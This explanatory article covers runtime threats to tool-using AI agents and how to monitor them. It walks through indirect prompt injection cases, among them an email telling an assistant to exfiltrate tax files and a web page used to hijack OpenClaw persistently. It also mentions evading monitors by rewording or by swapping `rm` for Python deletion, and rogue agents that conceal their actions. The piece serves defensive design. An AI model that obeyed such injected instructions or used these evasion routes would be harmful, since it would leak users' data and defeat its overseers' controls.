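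## AI agents that use tools: which threats to watch at runtime

A monitor can check a plant's water levels against physical laws, but no such laws govern an AI agent that answers email or writes software. An attacker can hide instructions for the agent in almost any text it reads. Rankings of threats to agents rest mostly on expert judgement and disagree widely about where this threat belongs. A designer can monitor the text an agent reads, which may reveal an attack early, or the actions it is about to take. It is usually better to start with actions, because a rule about sending private files applies however the attacker worded the instruction.

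### Why any text can be an attack

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do and uses tools to do it, such as an email account, a web browser or a program that runs code. As *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes, the user gives an instruction, the model plans an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next action, until the task is finished.

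The model receives the user's instruction and the tools' results as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material that the agent will read while doing a task for someone else.

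Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the day's messages. One message contains an instruction to find the user's tax documents and send them to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it emails the files from the user's own account. The outgoing email passes every check of who sent it, just as a correctly signed but harmful command to a spacecraft would.

Attackers can reach an agent through more than emails. LatticeFlow, a company that assesses AI systems, lists deceptive tool results, malicious files, forged messages from other agents and poisoned data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that the agent saves to its memory and follows in later sessions.

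The attacker can also reword the instruction. If it has ten phrases and each has five equivalent wordings, there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, versions of the same attack, so a monitor that matches known wordings is unlikely to catch it.

### Votes and incident records

The best-known risk rankings come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. It publishes one list of ten risks for applications that contain a language model and another for agents. For the 2026 edition of the application list, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents.

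According to Invicti, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders chose this weighting so that one noisy year of data could not override the judgement of practitioners.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used only incident data. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible but hard to test, because the count would also be low if successful injections were rare, or if victims reported the leaked data without discovering the hidden instruction that caused the leak. Like sightings on company networks, incident records partly reflect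 what defenders can detect.

It is also unclear how prompt injection kept first place. If OWASP had averaged the two ranks with these weights, prompt injection would have scored at best

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where the vote and the incidents fully agree. If it came second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, or made an exception.

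Misinformation had the widest gap in the other direction, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. It often results from a model's own errors rather than an attack, so a team choosing security monitors could reasonably handle it separately. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third, means an agent has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. The best remedy is usually to remove the excess, which also leaves less to monitor.

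### Ten threats to agents

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced the separate list for agents. Hundreds of experts contributed, and a board of specialists reviewed it. The announcement names real examples for six of the ten entries:

| Entry | What happens | Example named |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
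| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its role | None |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component the agent loads | GitHub MCP exploit |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Text leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted memories change later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
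| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve harm | None |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues its own aims | Replit |

One example shows that a threat is real but not how often it occurs. The entries also overlap. A hidden instruction (entry 1) could make an agent run an attacker's code (entry 5), which could then poison its memory (entry 6). A monitor on code execution might interrupt all such attacks, so monitoring each of the ten entries separately would waste effort.

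MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, sorts techniques by evidence instead of by risk. MITRE defines three levels of maturity:

- **feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic setting;
- **demonstrated:** it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system;
- **realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

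*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter for selecting techniques by maturity level and reports that ATLAS now publishes monthly updates. The maturity levels are easier to check than a vote because each depends on a documented event. But a technique needs only one real incident to reach the highest level, so the levels don't measure frequency or harm.

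### Scoring an assistant that leaks files

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), in version 0.8, scores individual weaknesses. It starts with the ordinary CVSS score for a software weakness and adds to it according to how much the agent can do:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M.

F is the sum of ten factors, each graded 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 0.5 for a theoretical attack, 0.97 if someone has shown how to do it, and 1 if attackers are using it. M is 1 with weak defences, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

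Here are possible grades for the email assistant:

| Factor | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It sends email without asking |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can only read files and handle email |
| Language | 1 | Ordinary text determines its actions |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses information from one mailbox and one set of files |
| Unpredictability | 1 | The same message can lead to different actions |
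| Opacity | 0.5 | Its logs record actions but not reasons |
| Memory | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same account |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own settings |

The factors add up to 5. If the weakness has a CVSS score of 7, an assumption for this example, then with weak defences and a published method of attack

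AIVSS = 7 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 8.455,

which rounds to 8.5, or "high". Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Attackers are already using the method | 8.5 |
| The attack is only theoretical | 7.8 |
| The assistant can't send email without approval (autonomy 0) | 8.2 |
| Strong defences | 5.7 |

Requiring a person's approval for every email lowers the score by only 0.3 if the assessor counts it just as less autonomy. If the assessor also counts approval as a strong defence, the score falls to 5.5. The judgement about defences therefore affects the score much more than any of the ten factors. OWASP acknowledges that the value of 0.67 is provisional and came from agreement among the designers, and plans to adjust it using experience from real deployments.

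The scores also don't separate threats well. OWASP rates seven of its ten worked examples critical and the other three high. It advises users to treat scores within the same band as equivalent, so the ten examples fall into only two groups. Strandberg and colleagues' ranking of attacks on cars had the same problem.

### One threat, six positions

The rankings disagree most clearly about hidden instructions. The application list calls the threat prompt injection, the agent list calls it goal hijack, and AIVSS calls it goal and instruction manipulation. The categories are not identical, but they overlap heavily:

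| Ranking | Position |
|---|---|
| Application list, experts' vote | First |
| Application list, incidents alone | Outside the top ten |
| Agent list | First |
| AIVSS list, in order of severity | Last of ten |
| AIVSS survey of experts, December 2025 | Among the top three |
| AIVSS worked examples | Last of ten, with a score of 7.1 |

OWASP says that the agent list is largely based on the AIVSS categories, so these six opinions are not all independent. The low score is for a worked example in which an attacker gradually steers an assistant without tools into giving inaccurate answers, which does little harm. The email assistant belongs to the same category but scores 8.5 because it can send private files.

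The surveyed experts also seem to see only small differences between the ten risks, since the average ratings all fell within a range covering 31% of the scale. A team would probably learn more by scoring the worst things its own agent could do than by copying the order of any published list.

### Inspecting the text or checking the action

An input monitor looks for a precursor by inspecting each email, web page or tool result for signs of injection before the model reads it. An action monitor looks for the effect the attacker wants by checking each tool call against rules before the tool runs. It might check who will receive a file, which website the data will go to, or how much money the agent has spent.

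The input monitor can act earlier, but it has to interpret text that an adversary wrote to deceive it. Wang and colleagues describe research by Zhang and colleagues in which attackers wrote harmless-looking content that made applications produce malicious responses. Filters that flag statistically unusual text were ineffective against this content.

The two monitors also face different numbers of innocent events. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails, one of which contains an injection that the model obeys half the time. That makes 0.5 leaks on average. The input monitor detects 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails. The action monitor detects 90% of leaks, but it also flags the 20 private files that the user really wants to send to new recipients. All these numbers are invented:

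| Monitor | Leaks prevented | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | 0.45 | 100 |
| Outgoing files | 0.45 | 20 |
| Alarm only if both find something | 0.41 | 0.2 |

The action monitor prevents as many leaks with a fifth of the false alarms, because sending a private file to a stranger is much rarer than receiving an email. Combining the two monitors nearly eliminates false alarms if their errors are independent. The combination works like the drone's rule that linked a suspicious command to later oscillation, and it may similarly fail to connect events that are far apart in time, such as an injection that enters the assistant's memory and the leak it causes a week later.

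Spending is another effect that doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the request. Unbounded consumption, in which attackers make a system run up huge costs, rose from tenth to sixth in the application list. Invicti notes that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because one crafted request can trigger very expensive computation. A limit of 100 requests an hour allows $1 of spending if each request costs one cent, but $200 if each costs $2. A spending cap of $10 an hour would stop the $2 requests after five.

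OWASP also favours controlling actions. It recommends assuming that attackers will eventually fool the model, and limiting what the model can do and what its output can reach. The foundation has taken over the Agent Control Standard, which extends OWASP's guidance to enforcing rules at runtime. Input monitors still help with attacks that involve no unusual action, such as an injection that makes an assistant leave a warning out of a summary.

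### One AgentSpec rule, step by step

AgentSpec is a language for writing action rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user probably means their son, but the agent might pick a colleague with the same name. This rule guards against the mistake:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
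end
```

The rule works like this:

1. The model plans a transfer. AgentSpec intercepts the plan before the banking tool runs.
2. The planned action matches the trigger, "Transfer", so AgentSpec evaluates the condition after "check". The exclamation mark means "not".
3. If the recipient is a family member, the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead.
4. If not, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user.
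5. The agent makes the transfer if the user approves. Otherwise, the task ends.

AgentSpec intervenes only when all of a rule's conditions are true. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider its plan. Reconsidering seems the weakest option against injection, because the hidden instruction may still influence the model when it reviews the plan.

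The rule is short because a separate function, `is_to_family_member`, checks whether the recipient is a family member. Someone has to write this function and give it a list of family members, preferably one that the agent can't edit. AgentSpec also gives such functions the user's original instruction and the agent's earlier steps, so a rule for the email assistant could flag a private file whenever the recipient does not appear in the user's request.

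AgentSpec checks its rules before the agent's action runs, so the check doesn't have to be faster than the attack. When an agent tries to transfer money, for example, the money stays in the account until the check finishes. A drone, by contrast, can break up while its monitor is still measuring an oscillation.

### What AgentSpec caught

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec by giving 750 risky requests in 25 categories to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and their handwritten rules flagged 333 of these (79%).

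The paper reports that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of risky code. That figure probably excludes two categories in which the agent ran code 58 times but inspection showed that the code lacked the requested flaw. In the other categories, AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of 364 cases, or 91%. Most of the unflagged cases were side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25.

The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they could not do harm. About 17% of the alarms were therefore false, even though every request was meant to be risky. The share of false alarms would probably be much higher in ordinary use, where most code is harmless.

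They also tested a household robot agent on dangerous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it completed between 15% and 79% of the tasks in each of nine hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With rules, it completed none in any category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. In a third test, self-driving software obeyed traffic laws in all eight scenarios that had previously led to violations.

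Evaluating the conditions was fast, averaging 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot. If a rule requires asking the user, it takes as long as the user takes to reply.

Writing rules by hand is slow, so the researchers also had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but they sometimes covered only the cases in the examples it was given, such as particular system files, and missed similar ones. For the robot, the paper reports 95.56% precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and 70.96% recall (the share of dangerous plans that the rules caught). Elsewhere it describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is inconsistent with that recall. One generated rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

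In all these tests, the risky instructions came from the user, not from text hidden in an email or web page. An action rule applies the same way whoever gave the instruction, so the results should partly carry over to hidden instructions. But attackers can adapt to the rules. For example, one suggested check looks for the command `rm`, which deletes files, and an attacker could have the agent use Python's deletion functions instead. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, which probably made the rules look more effective than they would be against a new attack.

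The evaluation doesn't include an input monitor either, so it can't show which kind works better. A fair comparison would send the same mixture of ordinary and injected emails through both kinds, using several models, and record leaks, false alarms and delays. Some tools for this already exist. OWASP lists AgentDojo, an environment for testing attacks and defences on agents, and Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that stage prompt injection against company chatbots and let the user choose among models.

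### A web page that took over OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can carry out tasks across a user's systems without continuous supervision. *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, an attack diagram dated 3 February 2026, describes how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer took control of it. They hid instructions in a web page. When OpenClaw read the page, it silently ran a malicious script. The script added instructions to the text that OpenClaw's model receives at the start of future sessions, so an attacker could keep sending it new commands.

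This demonstration had no victims, but real attackers are interested in the same weakness. Trellix, a security company, reports that they are using emails and documents to hijack OpenClaw. MITRE (2026) investigated several incidents involving the agent. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE's researchers mapped the attackers' steps to find the choke points they rely on.

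The HiddenLayer attack offers four opportunities for detection:

| Step | Monitor that could detect it | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw reads the page | Input monitor, if it recognizes the hidden instructions | Yes |
| OpenClaw is about to run the script | Action monitor on code execution | Yes |
| The script changes the instructions for future sessions | File monitor outside the agent | Too late to stop the script, but possibly in time to prevent lasting control |
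| The attacker sends new commands | Network monitor | Too late to prevent the takeover |

The strongest candidate is a rule that pauses OpenClaw before it runs any script from a website the user has not approved. The rule doesn't have to interpret the web page, and the script can't do anything during the pause. Once the script runs, a monitor that sees only OpenClaw's tool calls may miss the rest of the attack, because the script can change files without using the agent's tools. The script might also disable a monitor that runs with the same permissions.

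The rule would also interrupt people who regularly have OpenClaw install software. If they get used to approving every request, they may approve the malicious script too, especially if the agent gives a convincing reason for running it. It may be safer to block scripts from unknown websites outright and have the user add trusted sites to a list that the agent can't change.
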